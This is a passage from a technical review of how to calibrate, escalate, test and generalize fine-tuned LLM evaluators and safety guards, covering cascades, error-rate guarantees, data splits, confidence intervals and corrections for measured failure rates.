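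When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the generator mostly failed, the evaluator became overconfident. Its mean score was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. It still ranked solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.89. A changed base rate probably explains part of the overconfidence, since about 36% of the solutions used for the fit were correct. The scores were too low on the full problem set, where the generator solved most problems at least half the time, and too high on the hard problems. A fixed b would produce this pattern. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about 100 labelled solutions to hard problems but haven't yet tried it.

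### Abstaining and escalating

An evaluator with useful confidence scores can pass its uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person. In an early cascade like this, Huang and colleagues measured a fine-tuned judge's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were, minus the same measure for the model before fine-tuning. They sent the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7 to 77.5, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3, so choosing by confidence accounts for roughly 3 of the 8 points gained.

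Li and colleagues tested a cascade from Jev to GPT-6. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it to 1,610 new pairs. The cascade escalated 31% of the new pairs and reached 93.4% accuracy overall, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's cost. It beat GPT-6 because the two models made different mistakes. The same procedure failed with GPT-5.6 as the stronger model. It produced a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points.

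A more cautious rule takes the small number of labels into account. For each labelled text, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

mean(d) − 1.645 × sd(d) / √n ≥ −0.02

so that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two points. If the cascade does worse on 2 of 100 texts and better on none, the mean is −0.02, but the left side is −0.043 and the rule rejects the threshold. In simulations with about 100 labels, this rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to 5%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

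Escalation works only if the evaluator has low confidence when it is wrong. On 200 general answers with no source document to check against, Jev was right 53.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so no confidence threshold can reliably separate them from its correct judgments.

### Escalation with guarantees

Some methods choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts provably stays below a limit. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combined such a guarantee with a cascade of increasingly strong judges. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

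*SCOPE* treats a threshold as acceptable if the accepted verdicts in the labelled set include at most α × (number accepted) − 1 errors, where α is the error limit. At a limit of 10%, that allows 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts. Badshah and colleagues measured error rates of 9.7–9.9% on new examples, but on one benchmark their smallest judge could accept only 25% of cases. On that benchmark, accepting every verdict with a stated confidence of at least 90% gave error rates of 18–25%.

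This guarantee holds on average over many possible labelled sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a stricter test, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. For a developer who sets a limit of 10% on the error rate, the test allows at most 4 errors in 100 accepted verdicts. The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and searching through many thresholds weakens it. Average error rates still stayed within the limit in all the paper's tests.

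Their judge checks factual answers. When it is uncertain, it reads three web search results and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain. For one 8-billion-parameter judge with an error limit of 20%, this raised the share of cases it decided from 7% to 82% on a set of real search questions. The pharmacy evaluator couldn't use this method, because finding a fact on the web doesn't show that the leaflet supports it.

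Two newer papers address weaknesses in the confidence score. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that higher confidence does not reliably mean fewer errors when a judge picks the best of many answers, and splits the decision into two calibrated stages to restore that relationship. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator. In repeated tests with 500 labels, this estimator met the agreement target more often than the usual confidence measures did.

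All these guarantees require the labelled texts to be of the same kind as those the evaluator judges in use, and Antunes and colleagues point out that synthetic data can't ensure this. The guarantees also limit the error rate across all accepted verdicts combined. If only 2% of texts should be flagged, an evaluator that never flags anything is wrong 2% of the time and so meets a 5% limit. The developer of the pharmacy evaluator would therefore need a separate limit for "supported" verdicts, well below 2%. To show with the Clopper–Pearson bound that at most 0.5% of these verdicts are wrong, the developer would need at least 598 labelled answers that the evaluator accepts as supported, even if it makes no mistakes on them.

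## Testing on held-out examples

A developer can test an evaluator by comparing each verdict with a label and counting the errors exactly. A generator's test has no such answer key, so people or other models rate its answers, and two careful raters may prefer different ones. But an evaluator's measured recall of 97% is a poor guide to its recall on new texts if it trained on near copies of the test texts, or if the developer picked it because it did well on them.

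### A separate set for each decision

A developer uses labelled examples for several decisions, and each decision fits the evaluator a little more closely to the examples behind it.

| Set | What the developer decides with it | What goes wrong if it doubles as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Memorized examples count as skill |
| Tuning | Learning rate, number of passes, prompt wording, which checkpoint to keep | The luckiest candidate looks like the best one |
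| Threshold | The threshold and any rescaling of the scores | The false positive rate lands near its target automatically |
| Final test | Nothing | |

Tuning on the test set can greatly inflate the measured results. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 50 positives, and each has a true recall of 90%. If their errors were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 97%. Real checkpoints share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but removing it requires testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh examples.

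Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that developers of prompted judges rarely keep one set of examples for refining the judge and another for checking it. Rewriting a prompt after reading the judge's mistakes is also tuning, even though no weights change.

Antunes and colleagues, who model court communications, open their held-out data once, after fixing the metrics and decision rules. They also restrict the development set to a closed list of permitted queries, with a budget for each experiment, because every look at a result can influence the next choice. If they train a model after opening the held-out data, they label it as such and don't use it to decide whether the design passed.

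### Keeping related examples together

The usual way to make a test set is to pick 20% of the examples at random. This leaks information when examples are related. If every question has two answers, the training data will contain the other answer for about 80% of the test answers. If every question has ten, it will contain at least one other answer for practically all of them. The evaluator may then remember that a particular leaflet has no Sunday hours, and judge the test answer correctly without having learned to check a leaflet.

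A text and its edited twin can also end up in different sets, one in training and the other in test. Because the two have opposite labels, an evaluator that memorized the training text's label would get the test text wrong, so this kind of leak can lower the score. Perhaps more often, the training text makes the test text easier to judge, because it has already drawn the evaluator's attention to the detail that matters. Either way, the score doesn't measure how well the evaluator judges unfamiliar texts.

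*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a split that prevents both leaks. It groups everything derived from one idea into a component: the original prompt, its harmless or harmful counterpart, every rewording and encoding, and all the translations. A hash function assigns each whole component to the training, evaluation or test set, and the same seed always reproduces the same split. Searching for duplicate strings wouldn't be enough, since a prompt and its Swahili translation may have no words in common. The company also used only the training portions of public benchmarks, and kept prompts derived from benchmarks out of its own final test.

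When texts are built from templates, the split needs to happen before the texts are generated. Two synthetic court communications can have different names and dates but share every phrase that determines the label. Antunes and colleagues therefore first sort themes, vocabulary, templates, evidence phrases and fictitious organizations into training, validation, selection and test groups. The groups share no items or paraphrases. They fit temperatures on the validation group and choose thresholds on the selection group.

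For the pharmacy evaluator, a component would be a leaflet with all its questions, answers, edits and translations. If a chain of pharmacies prints the same leaflet with different addresses, all the copies should be in one component.

### What each split can show

The choice of what to hold out determines what the developer can claim afterwards.

| Held out of training | Claim the result supports | Main thing it leaves untested |
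|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The evaluator can judge new answers to familiar questions | New questions |
| Prompts | It can judge answers to new questions | New source documents |
| Source documents | It can check answers against new leaflets | Answers from new generators |
| Generators | It can judge the answers of a model absent from training | Generators unlike any in the test |
| Templates | It can judge synthetic texts with new wording | Real texts |
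| The most recent period | It would have worked on texts written after its training data | Changes still to come |

A split by time is closest to real use, but questions, documents and generators all change at once, so a developer can't tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. To find the cause, the developer can hold out one of these at a time, then hold out several together to measure the final accuracy.

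In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new questions from that of new generators. They collected 20 responses from each of nine generators to every question in a set of mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the mathematics questions, four older or smaller generators were right 17–26% of the time, and five stronger ones were right 42–50% of the time. Each test item paired a right and a wrong response from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the right one.

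All the judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new responses to questions they had trained on. A random split of the responses would have hidden this difference. On the mathematics questions, judges trained on the weaker generators' responses also did worse on pairs from the stronger generators. Part of that drop could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining the judges on the stronger generators' responses consistently helped, so unfamiliarity with those responses was at least part of the problem. Judges trained on the stronger generators' responses did fairly well on pairs from the weaker ones. A developer who can run only one test with a held-out generator should therefore use the newest model available.

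*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. The researchers fine-tuned guard models on 80% of the texts from seven of the datasets, then tested them on the other 20% and on the two datasets they had held out entirely.

| Fine-tuned guard | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, new sources |
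|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 88.2% | 90.5 | 84.8% | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 88.6% | 90.9 | 83.9% | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 89.2% | 91.4 | 83.1% | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 89.0% | 91.3 | 81.5% | 36.9 |

F1 drops sharply for all four guards, partly because unsafe texts are rarer in the new sources. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that about 60% of the test texts from familiar sources were unsafe, against somewhere between 15% and 24% from the new ones. F1 falls when positives become rarer, even if the error rates stay the same. At 20% unsafe texts, Llama Guard's error rates on familiar sources would give an F1 of roughly 70, so the change in base rate could explain most of its fall to 66. It can't explain the Qwen3Guard results, since the larger model's figures imply a recall of only 23–35% on the new sources. This difference between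 the guards would have been obvious if Mo and colleagues had reported recall and the false positive rate separately.

### Baselines and subgroups

On the new sources in GuardZoo, a guard that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 76–85%. The larger Qwen3Guard, at 81.5%, may therefore be no more accurate than a constant verdict. A score needs a few such comparisons beside it:

| Comparison | What it means if the evaluator does little better |
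|---|---|
| The most common verdict, every time | The score comes mostly from the class ratio |
| A rule based only on length | The labels follow length so closely that the test can't show much else |
| A prompted judge | The fine-tuning may not have been worth its cost |
| A second person, labelling the same texts under the same rule | The labels may be too noisy to show further progress |

The developer should set the length rule's cutoff on the training data, as for any other evaluator. Some of the rule's success is legitimate, because longer answers make more claims and are therefore more likely to contain an unsupported one. But if the rule scores 80% and the evaluator 82%, the test needs short bad answers and long good ones.

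Antunes and colleagues compared one of their fine-tuned models with a simple classifier based on word counts. The task was to sort court filings into 28 types. On 9,092 test documents, the model matched the reference label 91.2% of the time, and the word-count classifier matched it 90.2% of the time. The model did much better on the eleven types with 50 or fewer test documents, where its average F1 was 0.75, against 0.37 for the classifier. Both reached 0.92 on the three largest types.

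A report should give recall and the false positive rate for each subgroup that matters in use, such as a language, topic, generator or length band. In a test of 17 languages, HaloGuard's smaller model flagged 23.9% of safe prompts on average. The rate was 16.2% for the European and Semitic group but 62.7% for the Southeast Asian group, so the average would be of little use to someone writing in Thai. The report should also give precision, calculated at the base rate expected in use rather than the one in the test set.

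### How uncertain is a measured rate?

Suppose the pharmacy evaluator catches 45 of 50 positives. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 50 positives would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. An evaluator with a measured recall of 84% on another 50 positives might be just as good as one with a measured recall of 90%.

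Arawjo simulated many ways of computing confidence intervals for samples of 15 to 100 and recommends Wilson's method for yes/no results. The better-known formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the proportion is near 0% or 100%. If the evaluator catches all 50 positives, that formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 93% to 100%. For samples under 100, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, because most versions were too narrow.

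If the evaluator catches 450 of 500 positives, the interval shrinks to 87–92%. At a base rate of 2%, finding 500 positives means labelling about 25,000 random answers, so most developers will search for likely positives instead.

All of these intervals assume that the test texts are unrelated. But the evaluator may get all ten positives about the same leaflet right or wrong depending on whether it interprets the leaflet's timetable correctly. If the correlation between errors on the same leaflet is 0.3, then 500 positives from 50 leaflets give only as much information as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 135, unrelated ones. The standard remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole leaflets, and Antunes and colleagues resample by scenario or court case for this reason. With only a few dozen leaflets, the bootstrap intervals may also be too narrow.

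To compare two evaluators, a developer should run both on the same texts and look at where they differ. If only A is right on 14 texts and only B is right on 4, McNemar's test ignores the other texts and calculates the probability that 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. In the mid-p version that Arawjo recommends, this probability is about 2%, so A is probably better. Separate confidence intervals for A and B could easily overlap and hide the difference.

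### Correcting a measured failure rate

Developers also use evaluators to measure generators, often by reporting the share of answers flagged. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the pharmacy evaluator flags 6.7% of a generator's answers when only 2% are bad, so the reported rate is more than three times the true one. If a new version of the generator halves the share of bad answers to 1%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.85%, which makes the improvement look small.

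A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening undoes the distortion. With specificity defined as one minus the false positive rate, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy evaluator, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of recall and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate, based on the variance

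[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n answers, θ is the corrected rate, s is the specificity measured on m₀ labelled negatives and r is the recall measured on m₁ labelled positives. If the developer measured both rates on 100 texts each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The estimate of 2% is then compatible with anything from 0 to about 7%.

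Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only five false alarms in 100 negatives. Lee and colleagues derive the best way to divide a fixed number of labels, which here is about ten negatives for every positive. Dividing 200 labels this way reduces the standard error to 1.9 points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of the same scientific papers, to estimate what share were similar. Its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a false positive rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier labels less than 3.2% of pairs as similar. With three errors in 94 pairs, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%, so a low corrected share is very uncertain.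 To account for this, the study randomly varies both error rates and resamples whole papers when it computes its intervals.

A developer who can collect 200 human labels could more simply label 200 random answers and ignore the evaluator. If the true rate is 2%, the standard error of that estimate is only 1 percentage point. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than human labelling alone, assuming unlimited verdicts from the evaluator. If the evaluator is right on 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, the correction does better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the evaluator is right on less than 85% of each, the correction never does better. None of the seven prompted judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

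### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023, uses the labels differently, to estimate the evaluator's bias. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator judges both this sample and a much larger set. The estimated bias is the share of the sample that the evaluator flags as bad minus the share that people find bad. The developer subtracts this bias from the share the evaluator flags in the larger set. Suppose the evaluator flags 6.7% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 others, it flags 6.8% and people find 2.2% to be bad. The estimated bias is 4.6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 2.1%.

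A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the evaluator counts:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. The developer chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods, and prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For the pharmacy evaluator at a base rate of 2%, with 500 random labels and 10,000 further verdicts, the formulas give:

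| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People's labels only | 0.63 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.19 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.02 |
| PPI++ with the best λ, about 0.25 | 0.55 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, by the equivalent of about 140 extra labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between verdicts and labels should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. This evaluator's is 0.23 when 2% of answers are bad. If half the answers were bad, the same error rates would give 0.72, and 500 labels would be worth about 1,600. The evaluator therefore saves the least labelling when failures are rare, which is when people would most like its help.

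Prediction-powered inference also needs the labelled sample to be random. Suppose the developer reuses the balanced test of 200 answers, in which the evaluator flagged 47.5% and people flagged 50%. The estimated bias is then −2.5 points, and the corrected rate is 9.2%, which is further from the truth than the raw 6.7%. Rogan–Gladen gives 2% with the same labels, because recall and specificity don't depend on the class ratio. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it, since people often collect calibration data separately from the texts they later want to measure.

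But a judge's recall and specificity can depend on which model generated the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. By the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, recall plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the judge did barely better than guessing.

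| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both generators | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each generator | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse, and the interval didn't show this. PPI++ got the direction right but the size wrong. Fiedler recommends measuring recall and specificity separately for each generator, publishing both with intervals, and making a weaker claim if they differ between generators or if the denominator is small. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the denominators didn't clearly differ and the generators were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

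Judge scores need a correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. In Arawjo's simulations of 1-to-5 ratings, tests run on raw judge scores found false differences most often when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures, a level researchers call almost perfect. This is probably because a precise judge has little random error, so even a slight preference for one group of texts becomes statistically significant.

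### When the test labels are wrong

Public benchmarks contain many doubtful labels. Mo and colleagues relabelled all 32,460 texts in GuardZoo using a single set of 15 unsafe categories. Three language models from different companies judged each text, and the researchers accepted the label if all three agreed on whether the text was safe and on the categories. This settled 20,133 texts (62%), and people decided the other 12,327 (38%). The 38% doesn't measure how many original labels were wrong, since the models could agree that a text was unsafe and differ only on the category. Although the paper calls the benchmark human-annotated, models alone settled most of the labels, and the process would have accepted any mistake that all three models made.

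*HaloGuard 1.0* shows how much label errors can matter. After its reviewers blamed the benchmark for most of the smaller model's apparent misses, the company recalculated the results:

| | Original labels | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| F1 | 90.9 | 95.3 |

Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, such as those for "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination", which the benchmarks had labelled as harmful. But the company reviewed only the cases where its model disagreed with the label. Cases where the model agreed with a wrong label still count as successes, so this kind of review can only reduce the error count.

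If labels are wrong at random, this bias is small. For example, if 5% of 1,000 texts are mislabeled, an evaluator that is right on 900 appears to be right on 860. A perfect review of its failures raises that to 905, five too many. The bias grows if the evaluator has learned the same mistakes as the annotators, because many of its errors then match the faulty labels and count as successes. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative because the reviewers didn't get through every failure, but that doesn't account for errors counted as successes.

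The reviewers also judged by the policy that the model had trained on, so any leniency in that policy would look like a benchmark error. People who don't work for the developer should therefore label a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, without seeing the model's verdict or the original label. Every model in the comparison should then be scored on the corrected labels. The company reviewed only its own models' failures, so its 95.3 isn't comparable with the other guards' scores on the original labels.

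### Agreement with a teacher model

When a language model supplied the labels, a held-out test measures how well the evaluator imitates that model. Antunes and colleagues took the reference labels for their test of court filings from the language model already in use at the company. They state that the 91.2% they report is agreement with that model, not accuracy against people's labels.

An evaluator's agreement with its teacher can differ widely from its agreement with people. Suppose an evaluator agrees with its teacher on 91% of texts, and the teacher agrees with people on 85%. The evaluator could agree with people on anywhere from 76% to 94% of texts, depending on how often it matches people in the 9% of cases where it differs from the teacher. Imitating the teacher more closely narrows this range towards 85%, because an evaluator that matched its teacher perfectly would repeat all of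 its mistakes.

The teacher can also affect which texts are in the test. In the court data, it left 87% of the documents without a type, and Antunes and colleagues kept these out of training. When they later ran the evaluator on 60,000 of them, it recognized 58% as outside its 28 types. It would have given the other 42% a type, and the 91.2% doesn't cover those cases.

Measuring how well an evaluator agrees with people requires human labels on a random sample of the texts it will evaluate. A few hundred labels are enough to reveal a large gap between the evaluator's judgments and people's. With 300 labels and a measured agreement of 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%. The annotators should not see the teacher's labels, because it is easy to accept a plausible label that is already on the screen.

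## What fine-tuning gains on one task and loses on others

A prompted judge needs no training labels, and a developer can give it a new criterion by rewriting the prompt. A fine-tuned evaluator takes more work to set up, so it is worth building only if it is clearly better at the task it was trained for. A developer who hopes to reuse it also needs to know how well it performs on other tasks.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

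Rafe and Das sent the same questions to eight decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text, and to four general language models. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder with under half a billion parameters, separately on each task's labels. The table compares DeBERTa's accuracy with that of the hosted decision model Jev and of a prompted Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

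| Task | DeBERTa, trained on the task | Jev | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 79.3% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Intent of a request, 150 options | 95.3% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Intent of a banking query, 77 options | 95.0% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Emotion, labels taken from hashtags | 93.8% | 50.4% | 47.4% |
| Emotion, labels that several raters agreed on | 75.6% | 60.4% | 57.3% |
| Politeness | 72.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
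| Whether a discussion will end in a personal attack | 59.2% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Whether a speaker holds a position of power | 58.6% | 60.8% | 61.4% |

DeBERTa was the most accurate model in the study on every task except the last. Some of its leads are too small to distinguish from noise, including those over Gemma on the 150 intents and over Jev on personal attacks. No model did well on the last two tasks, so their texts may not contain the answer.

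On the two emotion tasks, DeBERTa leads Jev by 43 points where the labels come from hashtags and by 15 points where they come from raters. The open decision model decider-2b, whose training data included the hashtag corpus, scored 80.3% on the hashtag task, 30 points above Jev. On the rater-labeled task, which was new to decider-2b, the two were practically level. Decider-2b had learned how the hashtag corpus assigns labels, and this helped little elsewhere.

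Antunes and colleagues cite this comparison to support narrow models, which an organization trains for its own decisions, but they concede that a general model is better for any other decision. Their own model takes a description of each option as input, so it can work with organization charts that weren't in its training data. On four such charts, it sent 37.6% of communications to the right office, compared with 15.2% for a simple word-matching method.

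### When a prompt is enough

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared a prompted Jev with the methods from 23 published papers, using 46 of those papers' English test sets. Jev beat the paper's method or came within half a point of it on 12 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the paper's method had not learned from the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

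The 12 matches were mostly simple judgments with self-explanatory label names. Jev scored 77.4 on FENICE, a factuality test where it judged each claim separately, compared with 65.7 for the published method. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect unsupported claims without training an evaluator.

An even closer match to the pharmacy task is CliniFact, which asks whether the abstract of a medical paper supports a claim. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its 1,260 training examples and reached an AUROC of 0.946. The same model without training reached 0.938 when it voted over ten runs. They also trained the model to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. There, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.859, because nobody could have written the relevant patterns into a prompt.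 (A small network trained from scratch on the same notes reached 0.858, so the gain came from the labels and not from the language model.)

Where Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan most often blamed a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators had chosen it for 150. This explanation is only partly confirmed, because adding sentences that stated such conventions raised scores by 2.5 points, while a full search for better questions raised them by 14.4.

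They then tested what 500 training labels could add, measuring the share of the gap between the prompt and the paper's method that each approach closed:

share closed = (new score − prompt's score) / (paper's score − prompt's score)

On a test of whether posts support or oppose something, the prompt scored 60.7, the improved questions 77.0 and the paper's method 81.2, so the questions closed 80% of the gap. The medians over 13 cases were:

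| Use of the labels | Gap closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Searching for better questions and fitting a small classifier to the answers | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning adapters on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

All but the first also used several hundred validation labels. The prompt had fallen short in all 13 cases, and eight were chosen because the gap was large, so the percentages don't describe an average task. In this sample, fine-tuning a large model was the most accurate use of the labels, but the best questions came close without training the model. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough, so it makes sense to test one on labelled examples first.

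### When "yes" has the wrong description

Each option in Rafe and Das's questions had a name and a description. In one experiment, they kept the descriptions and swapped the names. For the pharmacy evaluator, the option called "yes" would then have the description "every claim is supported", and "no" would have "at least one claim is unsupported". An evaluator that goes by the descriptions should pick the other name, which gives the same verdict as before.

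On the workflow questions, the swap changed 50.5% of Jev's verdicts, while repeating an identical request changed only 1.3%. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31, which is worse than guessing. The swap changed 84.0% of verdicts on the questions about power and 97.2% on those about personal attacks. Jev's verdicts evidently depend heavily on the everyday meaning of the names. When the names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of verdicts differed from those with the normal names. The remedy is therefore to use neutral names and put all the meaning in the descriptions.

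Some fine-tuned models were much steadier. Four open decision models changed 4 to 7 workflow verdicts in 100, compared with 17 to 49 for the general language models. Training had helped two of the four, which changed 30 and 34 fewer verdicts than the models they started from. The other two inherited their low rate from their starting models. Training doesn't guarantee steadiness, though, because the decision model Laya changed 91. Antunes and colleagues prepare their model for arbitrary names by making 30% of the option names in their synthetic data meaningless.

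### The judges of 2023 outside their own format

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well trained judges generalize. They evaluated each of four open judges on the others' test sets and on multi-turn conversations.

| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's scores, correlation | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | Compare pairs | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
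| PandaLM, 7 billion | Compare pairs | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | Do both | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | Grade single answers | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Prometheus did worse than random guessing when comparing two answers. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. This closed about half of its gap with JudgeLM, so the unfamiliar format caused much of the failure. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, generalized best. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, though Auto-J is nearly twice as large.

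Changing the criterion in the prompt barely affected the fine-tuned judges' accuracy on most tests. On the question-answering examples in HaluEval, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with a prompt about invented content and 59.6% with its original, general prompt, while GPT-4 reached 72.5%. Results were similar for Prometheus, although its developers had built it to follow a user's rubric. Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges had lost the ability to understand instructions in general. That is a little too strong, because a more specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on a set of safety comparisons.

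Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. When prompted to explain before judging, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the output format they had learned instead.

These judges were small, built on the weak open models of 2023, and trained on only one or two prompt templates. But the problem has persisted. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) still describes most specialized judges as inflexible, with Prometheus 2 as an exception because it accepts custom criteria. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) address these failures with data that trains a judge to follow the stated rubric and to give consistent verdicts whether it evaluates answers singly or in pairs.

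A specialized judge can also improve unevenly within its own format. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter judges with the Qwen2.5 model they started from. One had 54% fewer inconsistent verdicts than the original model. The other, JudgeLRM, had only 3% fewer, because it was more consistent in mathematics and safety but less consistent on factuality and on whether an answer keeps to the question.

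### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger describe two ways a newer model, Qwen3, can fail after training on a single criterion. In the first, which they call overflowing, the evaluator learns a broader criterion than the prompt states. For example, their cyberattack evaluator also flagged chemical harm and misinformation.

The training data explains how this can happen. It contained harmful and harmless conversations about computer security, and at least two rules fit those labels:

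| Conversation | In the training data | "Is this a cyberattack?" | "Is this harmful?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to break into someone's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how to protect an account | Yes | No | No |
| Asks how to make a chemical weapon | No | No | Yes |

Only the third row distinguishes between the rules, and the training data included no example like it. The wording may also have contributed, because the full version of the cyber prompt begins with an instruction to block requests "seeking to harm systems or people", and a chemical weapon harms people.

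In the second failure, sticking, the evaluator keeps answering the question it was trained on when asked a different one. Martin and Roger gave the model the same kind of training, then showed it conversations like those it had trained on but asked, "Is the user French?" It still answered "yes" for the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

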